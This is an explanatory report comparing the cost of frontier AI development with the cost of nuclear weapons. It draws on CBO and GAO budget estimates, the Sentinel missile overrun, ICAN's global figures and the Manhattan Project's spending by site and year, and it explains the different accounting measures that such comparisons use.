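# Comparing the Cost of Frontier AI with the Cost of Nuclear Weapons

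## What is being compared, and in what kind of money

Officials, analysts and journalists often compare the cost of frontier artificial intelligence (AI) with the cost of nuclear weapons. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies build the leading ones largely with investors' money, while governments pay for nuclear weapons. The nuclear figure is usually the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, though some comparisons use the cost of today's arsenal.

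How the cost of frontier AI compares with the cost of nuclear weapons depends heavily on what "cost" means. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for the United States Congress, estimates in *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) that the government's plans for its nuclear forces will cost $946 billion over ten years, or about $95 billion a year. AI therefore looks cheaper when compared with the ten-year total than with the yearly average.

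### Why governments make the comparison

A government that compares the cost of AI with the cost of nuclear weapons may want to know whether it can afford a large AI programme, how urgently it should act, or whether taxpayers should pay for it at all.

Affordability is the most ordinary of these concerns. Budget offices routinely compare the cost of one programme with that of another. CBO, for example, compares the cost of nuclear forces with total planned defence spending, because new submarines and missiles will compete with other defence priorities for money. Comparing nuclear weapons with AI extends this practice to spending that is mostly outside the public budget.

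The link to urgency is less direct. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how a state could tell that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at or above human level in every cognitive domain, had come within reach of a crash programme. Their models were the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme. In both, a powerful state saw an opportunity of the highest strategic importance and spent a similar share of national output on it at the peak. Large scientific projects without that geopolitical pressure, such as the particle collider at CERN, got far less. Past spending is some evidence of what a state will pay when it believes the stakes are high enough, but it is no evidence that the spending would succeed. Levin and Maas argue that the United States could have put 40% of its output into military nuclear research in 1932 and probably still had no bomb by 1935,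 because the basic science was too immature.

Their paper is out of date on who should pay. They expected an AI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". Six years later, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected AI investment of the largest cloud companies at hundreds of billions of dollars for the year. That figure covers a whole industry rather than a single project. Still, governments now have to ask what public money would add, rather than whether anyone except a state could find such sums.

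### The parts of each programme

A nuclear weapons programme consists mostly of the equipment and facilities that carry, control and maintain the weapons. CBO describes American nuclear forces as submarines that launch ballistic missiles, land-based intercontinental missiles, long-range bombers, shorter-range aircraft that carry bombs, and the warheads. The Department of Energy runs the laboratories and factories that maintain the warheads and make their parts. The Department of Defense runs the submarines, missiles and aircraft, along with the command, communication and early-warning systems that operators use to send orders, detect attacks and rule out false alarms. Defense bears about two-thirds of the planned cost.

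This money pays for both maintaining existing forces and replacing them. CBO's *Approaches for Managing the Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2017 to 2046* distinguishes sustainment, a series of small upgrades to a system already in service, from modernisation, which means refurbishing the whole system or building a new version.

A frontier AI programme depends on data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips, with the servers that house them, the network that connects them and the electricity supply that runs and cools them. "Compute" is the common word for both the chips and the work they do. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of these components for dozens of models and, for four of them, also the pay of the researchers, engineers and managers. Staff made up a large share of development cost, while energy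 made up only 2–6%.

AI companies use compute for several kinds of work. The final training run is the single large computation that produces a released model. Before it, a company runs experiments at various scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs accounted for only about a tenth of what OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent on research compute in 2024. People who talk about the cost of training a frontier model often mean only the final run. After release comes inference, which means running the trained model to answer users or do work. Inference has no real counterpart in a nuclear programme, because customers pay for it. It belongs in the comparison only if the question is what it costs to use a frontier model, rather than to have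 one.

It is hard to draw a line around the costs of either programme. CBO counts only a percentage of the cost of bombers, since they also fly conventional missions, and it leaves out missile defence and the clean-up of old production sites. Chips, like bombers, have more than one use. They can serve a frontier model one month and something quite different the next, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing and spending, judges that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Total industry spending therefore includes much more than the frontier models that most comparisons are about. Axios notes that some of it also pays for future capacity, such as data centre leases and power contracts.

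### The kinds of money

A hypothetical example shows how much honest cost figures for the same machine can differ. A public laboratory buys a machine for 100, and it loses value evenly over its five-year life. Planning the purchase costs 5, running the machine costs 10 a year, and scrapping it costs 5. One project has sole use of the machine for the first year. The legislature approves the full price in one vote, and the laboratory pays the supplier 40 in the first year and 60 in the second.

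| Kind of money | What it counts here | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Budget authority | What the legislature lets the laboratory commit to the purchase | 100 |
| Outlay | Cash that reaches the supplier in the first year | 40 |
| Capital expenditure | The price of the lasting asset | 100 |
| Amortised cost | The project's fifth of that price | 20 |
| Amortised cost plus running cost | The same fifth, with one year's operation | 30 |
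| Life-cycle cost | Planning, purchase, five years' operation and scrapping | 160 |
| Yearly average | Life-cycle cost over five years | 32 |
| Real cost | The purchase price today, if prices have doubled since | 200 |
| Share-of-GDP scaling | The same share of today's national output, if output in money terms has grown fivefold | 500 |

All of these are correct answers to the question of what the machine cost.

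Budget authority is the amount that a legislature makes available to an agency for a purpose. A CBO guide to budget terms explains that the agency then signs a contract, which creates an obligation, and later pays the bill, which is an outlay. The definition in the glossary of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, covers "immediate or future outlays" (GAO (2005)), so one year's authority can lead to payments over several years. CBO's nuclear projections count budget authority. Companies also commit to spending long before they pay. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams (2026)) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future compute. Those commitments resemble a government's obligations, so comparing them with a government's outlays last year would mix promised spending with actual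 payments.

On the AI side, the widest gap is between capital expenditure and amortised cost. Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power plants. Amortised cost is the part of an asset's price that one use takes up. Cottier and colleagues found that the chips and other hardware behind a frontier model cost ten to a hundred times as much to buy as the final training run used up, since a run lasts a small part of the hardware's life. They tie the hardware's loss of value to the arrival of better chips, so hardware worth 100 when new is worth about 72 a year later. The first year's use therefore accounts for about 28, compared with 20 for the invented laboratory. They recommend amortised cost for studying the economics of training and using models over time, and purchase cost for judging how hard it is to enter the field. A government that owns no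 chips would be entering the field, so purchase cost is the more relevant measure for it.

Many developers rent their compute. OpenAI owned little of the compute it used in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so its spending on compute was a running cost, while the chips' owners recorded the capital expenditure. Adding the two together counts the hardware twice. Cottier and colleagues also found that pricing training runs at public cloud rates gave figures about twice as large, on average, as estimates based on owning the hardware.

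Life-cycle cost is the broadest measure. GAO's *Types of Cost Estimates* defines it as the cost of everything needed to develop, produce, operate, maintain and dispose of a programme, including money already spent, regardless of the source of funds. A budget estimate typically covers only the next few years of that cost. The difference matters for weapons because aircraft and ships tend to cost a lot to operate relative to what they cost to develop and buy. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent would cover everything from the early experiments to the last day of inference.

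Cost growth is the amount by which a programme ends up costing more than planned. If the supplier's final bill for the machine had been 120, the extra 20 would be cost growth. CBO includes an allowance for cost growth in its nuclear total, based on the record of similar programmes.

Nominal dollars are in the prices of the year the money was spent, while real dollars are adjusted for inflation to one year's prices. GAO notes that cost estimators call these "then-year" and "constant-year" dollars. CBO's nuclear report uses both. Its figures are in nominal dollars, except in a passage on the Sentinel, a new land-based missile, where it uses 2020 dollars to match the programme's original estimate. A third method, scaling by share of gross domestic product (GDP, or national output), restates an old cost as the same fraction of today's GDP. This measures how heavy a burden the programme was for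 the country, whereas a real-dollar figure measures what the money would buy. For anything from the 1940s, the two methods give very different figures.

Last, costs can be reported per year or as a total over a chosen number of years. CBO's regular nuclear report covers ten years and its *Approaches* study covers thirty. AI spending changes too fast for even a year to be a natural unit. Josh You of Epoch AI, for instance, scales up one quarter of Anthropic's spending to a yearly rate (You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). When spending quadruples in a year, such a rate is well above what the company spent over the previous twelve months and, if growth continues, well below what it will spend over the next twelve.

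### Who produces the figures

Since the defence act for 2013, Congress has required the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to estimate the ten-year cost of nuclear forces, and CBO now updates the estimate every two years. It starts from the budget requests of the Departments of Defense and Energy, picks out the lines that concern nuclear forces and extends them beyond the five years that the departments plan in detail. Anyone can trace the public estimate back to published budgets. However, the estimate is a projection of the departments' plans. CBO cautions that the budgeted amounts are not its own independent estimates of what the forces will cost, and that it is not trying to predict future budgets.

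No law has produced a comparable series for AI. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), a summary of their own paper, Cottier and colleagues explain that they used developers' disclosures where these existed and credible outside reporting where they did not. The quality of the evidence varies from company to company, even within one table. When Epoch AI split the spending of three developers into research compute, inference, staff and the rest, its numbers for two Chinese firms, MiniMax and Z.ai, came from documents the firms had to publish to list their shares. Its numbers for Anthropic in 2025 came from press reports of the company's projections, and Epoch AI calls them "somewhat speculative".

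Denain and Wu consider share listings the best source so far, and a much larger one arrived in October 2026 with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Such a filing carries legal weight, though the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, does not vouch for its accuracy. Companies also write these filings for investors, who want to know about profit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. The operating loss for the same period was $693 million. A loss is the amount by which expenses exceed revenue, so neither figure is the cost of building AI. Adding the operating loss to the $16.3 billion of revenue gives operating expenses of about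 $17 billion.

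## How the yearly cost of a nuclear arsenal is estimated

CBO released the current edition of its nuclear cost report in April 2025 as publication 61224 (CBO, 2025). Its analysts make several choices when estimating the total, some of which change it by tens of billions of dollars.

### From a budget request to a ten-year total

The 2025 report is the sixth of the updates that the defence act for 2015 requires every two years. The law requires each update to be based on the budget requests of the Departments of Defense and Energy, regardless of how much Congress later approves. The 2025 report uses the requests for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). The departments submitted these in March 2024, so the plans behind the estimate were thirteen months old when it came out.

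The departments' detailed plans end in 2029, so CBO projects spending from then to 2034, using a method that depends on the kind of spending. For weapons with a published total cost, including the new ballistic missile submarines, the new air-launched cruise missile and the new engines for the B-52 bomber, CBO spreads the remaining cost over the later years to match the production schedule. Where the Department of Defense has not settled how many weapons it will buy each year, CBO calculates the slowest production rate that would bring them into service by the intended date. For personnel and maintenance, it assumes that activity stays at its 2029 level through 2034 while costs rise slightly faster than inflation, as they have in the past.

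Replacing a weapon also means running the old and new versions side by side, often for a decade or more. CBO assumes that half of each system's running cost is fixed and the other half varies with the number in service. Suppose an old missile force and its replacement would each cost 100 a year to run at full strength. Halfway through the changeover, each has fixed costs of 50 and variable costs of 25, so together they cost 150 a year. Modernisation therefore raises running costs for years, on top of the price of the new weapons.

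CBO counts only the costs it can tie directly to the nuclear mission. This is easy for a submarine built to launch nuclear missiles. For the two bombers with a large conventional role, the B-52 and the new B-21, it counts 25% of the cost. It chose that share after talking to operational staff and looking at how the Air Force organises its bombers. It counts the whole cost of the B-2 bomber and of nuclear-capable cruise missiles. If CBO counted the B-52 and B-21 in full, the ten-year cost of bombers would rise from $65 billion to $149 billion and the total for all nuclear forces from $946 billion to $1,040 billion. No percentage is obviously correct, because a country that wanted only the nuclear mission would still have to buy whole aircraft, although it could buy fewer of them. CBO makes a similar split for new missile-warning satellites in low orbit, assigning half of their cost to missile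 defence.

Besides missile defence and the clean-up of old production sites, CBO leaves out the dismantling of retired warheads, efforts to stop other countries from getting or keeping nuclear weapons, and a share of the armed services' general overheads. This makes sense for estimating what current plans will cost over the next decade, but less sense for estimating what it costs a country to be a nuclear power, since the pollution at the old sites comes from building the bombs. The difference could be large. *Premeditated* (2026), a report by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), cites a 2011 estimate by the disarmament group Global Zero that environmental and health costs, missile defence, threat reduction and preparation for accidents would together add more than 50% to the cost of the world's arsenals. That estimate is fifteen years old, and missile defence may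 account for much of the added cost.

The steps so far assume that every programme will stay on budget, so CBO adds an allowance for cost growth. It applies past rates of growth to broad categories of spending, such as procurement or research and development, rather than predicting which weapons will overrun. The allowance adds about 16% to the budgeted amounts overall, with 21% for the Department of Energy, which is rebuilding its warhead factories, and 14% for the Department of Defense. These are averages, and CBO cautions that the current programmes could do better or worse.

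### What the April 2025 estimate contains

The $946 billion total, in nominal dollars, consists of $817 billion for the departments' plans as laid out and a $129 billion allowance for cost growth.

| Function | 2025, $ billion | 2025–2034, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile submarines | 17.4 | 228 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 9.2 | 140 |
| Bombers (nuclear share) | 5.7 | 65 |
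| Other long-range nuclear activities | 1.9 | 21 |
| Shorter-range weapons | 0.8 | 15 |
| Warhead laboratories, factories and support | 16.7 | 193 |
| Command, communications and early warning | 14.1 | 154 |
| Total budgeted | 65.9 | 817 |
| Allowance for cost growth | – | 129 |
| Total | 65.9 | 946 |

The functions do not add up exactly because CBO rounds them.

Planned budgets rise from $65.9 billion in 2025 to a peak of $91 billion in 2031, then fall slightly, averaging about $82 billion a year. The headline average of $95 billion is higher because it includes another $13 billion a year for the cost overruns CBO expects. A comparison with what AI companies spent in 2025 should therefore use $66 billion, though one with a long-term national commitment could reasonably use $95 billion.

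The decade is also unusually expensive. Modernisation takes $460 billion of the $817 billion, or 56%. Of that, $309 billion is for new or refurbished missiles, submarines, bombers and their warheads, $79 billion is for command and warning systems, and $72 billion is for the Department of Energy's production facilities. The other $357 billion is for operating and sustaining the forces. For several decades after the Cold War, the United States mostly extended the life of its old weapons, and nearly all of them are now wearing out at about the same time.

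Nuclear forces received 3.9% of defence funding in 2014, when most of the big replacement programmes were still being planned. CBO estimates that their share will be 7.4% in 2025, 9.1% at its peak in 2031 and 8.4% over the whole decade, all without the allowance for cost growth. Their share of the Department of Defense's budget for developing and buying equipment is higher, at 11.8% over the decade, so they will compete most with other weapons for money there.

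### Why the ten-year total keeps rising

CBO's estimate of the ten-year cost of the U.S. nuclear arsenal almost doubled between its 2019 and 2025 reports. *Projected Cost of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Rises* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) gives totals of $494 billion for the 2019 report and $634 billion for the 2021 report. The total rose to $756 billion in the 2023 report and $946 billion in the 2025 report. Each report covers a different ten years, such as 2023 to 2032 in the 2023 report and 2025 to 2034 in the 2025 report, so the increase does not mean that the arsenal costs twice as much as it did.

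When CBO's ten-year window moves forward, two later, more expensive years replace the two earliest. In the latest update, 2033 and 2034, at a combined $174 billion, replaced 2023 and 2024, at $109 billion. That alone raised the total by $65 billion, without any programme costing more than CBO had previously expected. About $38 billion of the increase reflects weapons programmes that will by then be at a later, costlier stage of development or production, and the rest is inflation.

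To measure growth in the programmes themselves, CBO compares only the eight years that both reports cover. The estimate for those years, 2025 to 2032, rose from $551 billion in the earlier report to $643 billion in the later one, an increase of $93 billion after rounding, or 17%.

| Source of the rise | 2019 to 2021 report | 2023 to 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Higher budgets in the eight shared years | about $50 billion (36%) | $93 billion (49%) |
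| Moving the window, including inflation | about $70 billion (50%) | $65 billion (34%) |
| Larger allowance for cost growth | about $20 billion (15%) | $33 billion (17%) |
| Total rise | $140 billion | $190 billion |

Across the 2021 and 2025 updates, higher budgets for the same years account for roughly $143 billion of the $330 billion rise, or a little over two-fifths. Their share was larger in 2025, when the largest part of the rise came from programmes that had become bigger or more expensive. In 2021, half of the rise came from moving the period the estimate covers.

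Some of the $93 billion pays for weapons and satellites that were not in the earlier plans, and some reflects higher costs for what was already planned. The Biden administration had recommended cancelling a nuclear-armed cruise missile for ships and submarines, but Congress ordered the Department of Defense to continue it, which explains most of a $7 billion increase for shorter-range weapons. The Space Force also decided to launch many more missile-warning satellites. The largest increases over the eight years were $31 billion for the Department of Energy's laboratories and factories and $29 billion for command, communications and warning. Submarines added $15 billion. Land-based missiles added only $8 billion, which is surprisingly little given that their cost overrun is the most notorious in the arsenal.

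CBO's older thirty-year estimate put the cost of nuclear forces from 2017 to 2046 at $1.2 trillion. Its newer estimate for just ten of those years is more than three-quarters as large. The two are not strictly comparable because the older figure is in 2017 prices, and those ten years are also among the most expensive of the thirty. Even so, the older estimate is a poor guide to what the current plans will cost.

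### The Sentinel overrun

The Air Force is developing Sentinel to replace the Minuteman III, a land-based missile that has been in service for about fifty years. The Department of Defense estimated in 2020 that the programme would cost $78 billion, and by December 2023 it had raised that estimate to $106 billion. In January 2024 the increase triggered a review under the Nunn–McCurdy Act, which requires the department to re-examine any major weapon whose unit cost has risen past a set threshold. The department completed the review in July 2024, decided to continue with Sentinel, and raised the estimate to $141 billion, 81% above the 2020 figure.

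These figures are all in 2020 dollars, so inflation doesn't explain the increase. The Air Force planned to buy 659 missiles throughout, but the average cost of each, including its share of the rest of the programme, rose from $118 million to $214 million.

Most of the recent growth comes from parts of the programme other than the missile, which include replacing or rebuilding 450 silos and 45 launch control centres and laying new fibre-optic cable between them. Between the 2020 estimate and the one of December 2023, the planned cost of military construction rose from $6.9 billion to $19 billion, while the cost of procurement rose by about a fifth. The July 2024 review traced most of the later growth to the silos, the control centres and the changeover from the old missile to the new one. Officials had priced the ground works before they had a mature design for them. William LaPlante, then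 the Pentagon's head of acquisition, admitted at the time that officials' knowledge of these works had been "insufficient in hindsight to have a high-quality cost estimate", as Breaking Defense reported.

CBO's 2025 total includes $29 billion of this overrun and omits the other $34 billion, because it is based on the budget request for fiscal year 2025, which used the December 2023 estimate for Sentinel. CBO did not add the $34 billion itself because it did not know in which years the money would be spent. Restructuring the programme would delay it. A delay tends to lower spending at first and raise it later, and it also means paying to keep the Minuteman III in service for longer.

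Some of the omitted $34 billion will fall after 2034. Even if all of it fell within the ten years, it would raise the $946 billion total by less than 4%, before adjusting for inflation. But it would raise the $140 billion that CBO shows for land-based missiles by about a quarter. The total is still usable, but the missile figure is probably much too low.

As of 2026, Sentinel has no approved cost baseline. After the review, the department withdrew the programme's Milestone B approval, the permission to enter full development, along with the associated baselines. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) therefore gives the cost as "at least $141 billion" and describes the actual cost as uncertain. The first flight, now due in March 2028, is about four years late. The Air Force needs a new estimate to regain approval, a step that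 typically involves an independent estimate from the Pentagon's own cost analysts, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026).

Officials have given different dates for that estimate. In February they expected it at the end of the year, according to Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end* (2026). In April, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, told a Senate subcommittee that it would be ready in the summer (Salem, 2026, *Sentinel cost estimate to be provided this summer*). Aviation Week's later article, *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*, described the new figures as "not yet ready".

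The design has also changed since the $141 billion estimate. In spring 2025 the Air Force decided to dig 450 new silos instead of refurbishing the old ones. Air Force officials argue in *Delivering deterrence* that this avoids the unpredictable costs and safety hazards of excavating and retrofitting 450 structures that all differ. They may be right, but new silos have their own costs. The Air Force had expected to put them mostly on land it already owns, but Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that it may now have to buy sites for more than a quarter of them.

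Sentinel is the worst case in the nuclear programme, but not the only one. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Columbia class of ballistic missile submarines had one of the two largest cost increases among the 32 major programmes that the auditors examined closely. The first submarine is at least eighteen months behind its contracted delivery date. Submarines are the most expensive item in CBO's table, and land-based missiles are the next most expensive type of weapon, so the estimate due in 2027 will probably be higher again, even without the change in the years it covers.

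### Nine arsenals in one total

Journalists and campaigners usually take their figure for the worldwide cost of nuclear weapons from ICAN, which wants governments to abolish them and has published a yearly estimate since 2020. Its estimate for 2025 is $118.8 billion for the nine nuclear-armed states, 19% more than for 2024.

ICAN uses official budget figures where a government publishes them. Where a government does not, it uses an assumed share of military spending or a similar estimate. Its estimates cover the cost of developing and operating warheads and the systems that carry them. Like CBO, it leaves out environmental clean-up.

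| Country | 2025, $ billion | Share of military spending | How ICAN gets the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69.2 | 7% | Money voted for warheads plus the Pentagon's request |
| China | 13.5 | 4% | Assumed share |
| United Kingdom | 12.6 | 14% | Official accounts, less conventionally armed submarines |
| Russia | 9.5 | 5% | Estimate for 2021, raised by 6% a year |
| France | 7.7 | 11% | Official budget for deterrence |
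| India | 2.8 | 3% | Part of the defence research budget, doubled |
| Pakistan | 1.5 | 10% | Assumed share |
| Israel | 1.2 | 3% | 5% of military spending, after removing the cost of recent wars |
| North Korea | 0.7 | 6% | Assumed share of an assumed military budget |

The three Western states account for $89.5 billion, so about three-quarters of the total is based on official documents. The remaining quarter comes from weaker methods, which vary widely in quality. Pakistan's 10% agrees with a 2016 parliamentary report, but for North Korea, ICAN multiplies a South Korean estimate of national income by a military share from 2009 and a nuclear share from 2011.

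China is the most important of the uncertain cases. ICAN starts with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimate of China's military spending, $338.28 billion in 2025, and assumes that 4% of it went to nuclear weapons. The 4% comes from similar estimates in a 2011 study and a 2020 report by other disarmament groups. If the true share were 3%, China's nuclear spending would be $10.1 billion, and Britain would overtake it as the second-largest spender. At 6%, it would be $20.3 billion, 50% more than ICAN's figure. The world total would change much less, from about $115 billion at 3% to about $126 billion at 6%.

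Using a fixed share also means that estimated nuclear spending always grows exactly as fast as the military budget. ICAN reports that Chinese nuclear spending grew by 7% in 2025, but this method would not show whether China was spending a larger part of its budget on new missiles and warheads. The shares for the states with official figures run from 7% to 14%, which suggests that 4% may be low for China. The evidence is weak, though, because China may spend relatively more on its conventional forces than Britain or France does.

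The Russian figure depends even more on the method. SIPRI found that nuclear weapons took about 13% of Russian defence spending in 2010 and 2016, and ICAN used to apply that percentage every year. After Russia invaded Ukraine, its military budget grew, mostly to pay for conventional war. ICAN therefore raised its 2021 estimate by 6% a year instead, the rate at which one nuclear line in the Russian budget grew between 2021 and 2022. This correction is sensible, but it relies on one year's change in one budget line, and it greatly affects the result. Applying the old 13% to Russia's $191 billion of military spending in 2025 would give almost $25 billion instead of $9.5 billion.

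By ICAN's figures, Russia spends less on its 5,420 warheads than Britain spends on its 225. Part of the reason may be that ICAN converts roubles to dollars at the year's average exchange rate. Russian engineers and factories cost less in dollars than British ones, so a given sum probably buys more weapons in Russia. The same applies to China and India. Dollar totals are therefore a poor measure of how much these countries are building.

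ICAN's estimate for the United States, $69.2 billion, is only 5% above CBO's $65.9 billion for the same year. ICAN adds the $20 billion that Congress allocated for the Department of Energy's weapons work to the $49.2 billion that the Pentagon requested for modernising its nuclear forces. ICAN is slightly lower than CBO on the Department of Energy's part and about $4 billion higher on the Pentagon's. A likely reason for the higher Pentagon figure is that it includes the B-21 bomber, whereas CBO counts only a quarter of the bomber's cost.

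The close match suggests that ICAN has not inflated its American figure to suit its cause. It is weaker evidence that either number is exact, because the two cover somewhat different things. ICAN also says the United States "spent" the $69.2 billion, although most of it is a request for budget authority. The figure is more than a quarter below CBO's average of $95 billion a year because that average includes the expensive years around 2031 and the allowance for overruns. Quoting ICAN's figure for one year and CBO's average for the next would therefore suggest an increase that is not in any budget.

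### The British and French plans

France publishes a budget for deterrence (*dissuasion*), which was €6.9 billion in 2025. The budget covers warheads, missiles and submarines. It leaves out the Rafale, an aircraft that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, because France does not publish the nuclear share of its cost. CBO counts a quarter of the cost of American dual-use bombers as nuclear, so the French figure is lower than it would be under CBO's method.

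France also plans several years ahead, and its military programming law for 2024 to 2030 set aside 13% of planned defence spending, or €53.7 billion, for nuclear forces. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would increase its number of warheads, and the next month the government added €36 billion to the defence plan as a whole. ICAN estimates the new nuclear total by taking 13% of the enlarged plan, which gives €58.4 billion, or an average of €8.3 billion a year. Because the government revised the plan after deciding to expand the arsenal, nuclear forces may well receive more than 13% of the new money.

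The British accounts are harder to use because the Ministry of Defence groups nuclear weapons with nuclear propulsion. Its Defence Nuclear Enterprise cost £10.9 billion in 2024–25 and includes submarines that run on reactors but carry only conventional weapons. ICAN subtracts £1.3 billion for these submarines. This covers spending on building two classes, the Astute and the new submarine that Britain is developing with Australia and the United States, and 60% of an earlier year's maintenance bill, because six of the ten submarines then in service were conventionally armed. That leaves £9.6 billion for nuclear weapons, 17% more than the year before.

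ICAN cites a parliamentary research report that puts the cost of building new nuclear systems at £128 billion from 2023 to 2033, plus operating costs of about 6% of the defence budget. Spread over ten years, construction alone would cost £12.8 billion a year, a third more than ICAN's figure of £9.6 billion for the whole British arsenal in 2024–25. This is probably both because spending has to rise steeply in the coming years and because the ten-year plan includes conventionally armed submarines that ICAN excludes from its yearly figure. Comparing the two figures directly therefore probably overstates how fast the cost of the weapons is growing.

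In December 2023 Britain's National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, judged the Ministry of Defence's equipment plan for 2023 to 2033 unaffordable. It identified the rising cost of the nuclear programme as one of the main causes.

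## What the Manhattan Project cost and why it became the yardstick

The Manhattan Project cost the United States about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, part of its study of American nuclear spending, gives $1.89 billion through the end of 1945. Stine (2009), in the Congressional Research Service report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, gives $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946. Both figures come from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the project's plants in January 1947, so the difference is probably just the extra year of spending. Some sources misdate the larger figure. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, for instance, gives $2.2 billion as the Army's spending "by the end of the war".

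### Where the money went

| Site or purpose | $ million, to end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge: K-25 gaseous diffusion plant | 512 | 27% |
| Oak Ridge: Y-12 electromagnetic plant | 478 | 25% |
| Oak Ridge: S-50 thermal diffusion plant | 16 | 1% |
| Oak Ridge: headquarters and utilities | 156 | 8% |
| Oak Ridge: Clinton Laboratories | 27 | 1% |
| Hanford plutonium works | 390 | 21% |
| Uranium and other special materials | 103 | 5% |
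| Los Alamos weapons laboratory | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Most of the money went to making the explosive material. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so engineers had to separate the two by a tiny difference in mass. Nobody knew which method would work on an industrial scale, so the Army built huge plants for two of them, K-25 and Y-12, which together took 52% of the budget. Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project* describes how the Army ended up running three methods in sequence. The S-50 plant raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.86%, K-25 raised it to 23%, and Y-12 raised it to an average of 84%.

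Hanford's reactors made plutonium, the other possible bomb fuel, and used graphite to slow neutrons so that the chain reaction could continue. The heavy water plants were a backup in case graphite worked poorly, and the project used little of their output. The project therefore spent a good part of the $2 billion because it did not know what would work and had no time to find out.

Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80% of the project's spending went to producing uranium and plutonium. The share is 74% if one counts only the three uranium plants and Hanford, 84% with the rest of Oak Ridge, and 90% with raw materials and heavy water as well. Los Alamos, where Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bomb, took 4%. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, argues that the project was more a feat of industrial production than of science, and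 that popular histories dwell on Los Alamos partly because stories about physicists are more entertaining than stories about large buildings.

The official history also divides the spending into $1,382 million for "plant" and $508 million for "operations". It doesn't define these terms, but Wellerstein takes "plant" to mean construction and other one-off costs, and "operations" to mean labour, electricity and other daily expenses. On that reading, nearly three-quarters of the money paid for a production system that could keep making bombs.

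This makes the cost per bomb misleading. Brookings divides the spending up to August 1945 by the four devices the project had produced, one of which was never used, and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. A fifth bomb would have cost far less because the plants already existed, but it is unclear how much less, since officials seem not to have tracked it. The $2 billion is mostly a purchase cost, so its closest AI counterpart is the price of building data centres rather than the amortised cost of a training run.

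### Spending by year

Spending is much less well documented by year than by site. Wellerstein puts all American government spending on nuclear fission from 1939 to 1941 at around $15 million. In 1944 the Army spent an average of $2.5 million a day, or about $915 million over the year, almost half of everything spent by the end of 1945. Subtracting the Brookings total from Stine's leaves roughly $300 million for 1946. The remaining years, 1942, 1943 and 1945, together account for a little under $1 billion.

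Spending peaked well before anyone could be sure of success. According to Atomic Archive, it had reached $100 million a month by mid-1944. At that point, Y-12 was having trouble starting up, and K-25 still lacked a usable version of the porous barrier its method depended on.

The project also cost far more than planned. Stine reports an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. During 1942 the government's leading science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, recommended an all-out effort costing $400 million. President Roosevelt approved $500 million in late December, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information. The final bill was more than four times what Roosevelt approved and about fifteen times the original estimate, although the estimate covered fewer years. Sentinel's 81% cost increase looks modest in comparison. But Congress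 scrutinizes Sentinel's spending, whereas congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project gave it what amounted to a blank cheque in February 1944.

### The comparison with Apollo and energy research

Some policymakers wanted a crash programme for energy and cited the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings as models. Stine wrote the Congressional Research Service report in response, comparing the two projects with federal research on energy technology since the oil shock of 1973.

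| Programme | Total, billions of 2008 dollars | Fiscal years | Average per year, billions | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | 22 | 5 | 4 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | 98 | 14 | 7 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy technology, 1974–2008 | 118 | 35 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The programmes rank differently depending on the measure. Energy research cost the most in total but the least per year. The Manhattan Project and Apollo took the same share of GDP at their peaks, but Apollo took more than twice the share of federal spending because federal spending was much larger relative to the economy during the war.

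The Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4% of GDP has become the standard figure for a national crash programme, but Stine's report appears to attach it to the wrong year. The report dates the peak to 1946, while Brookings dates it to 1944. The later date can hardly be right if only about $300 million of the total was spent in 1946. The percentages also fit the earlier date. If the project took 1.0% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP, federal spending must have been about 40% of GDP, as it was in 1944 and 1945. By 1946 it had fallen to about a quarter. The $915 million spent in 1944 was also about 0.4% of that year's GDP, so the 0.4% figure is probably correct.

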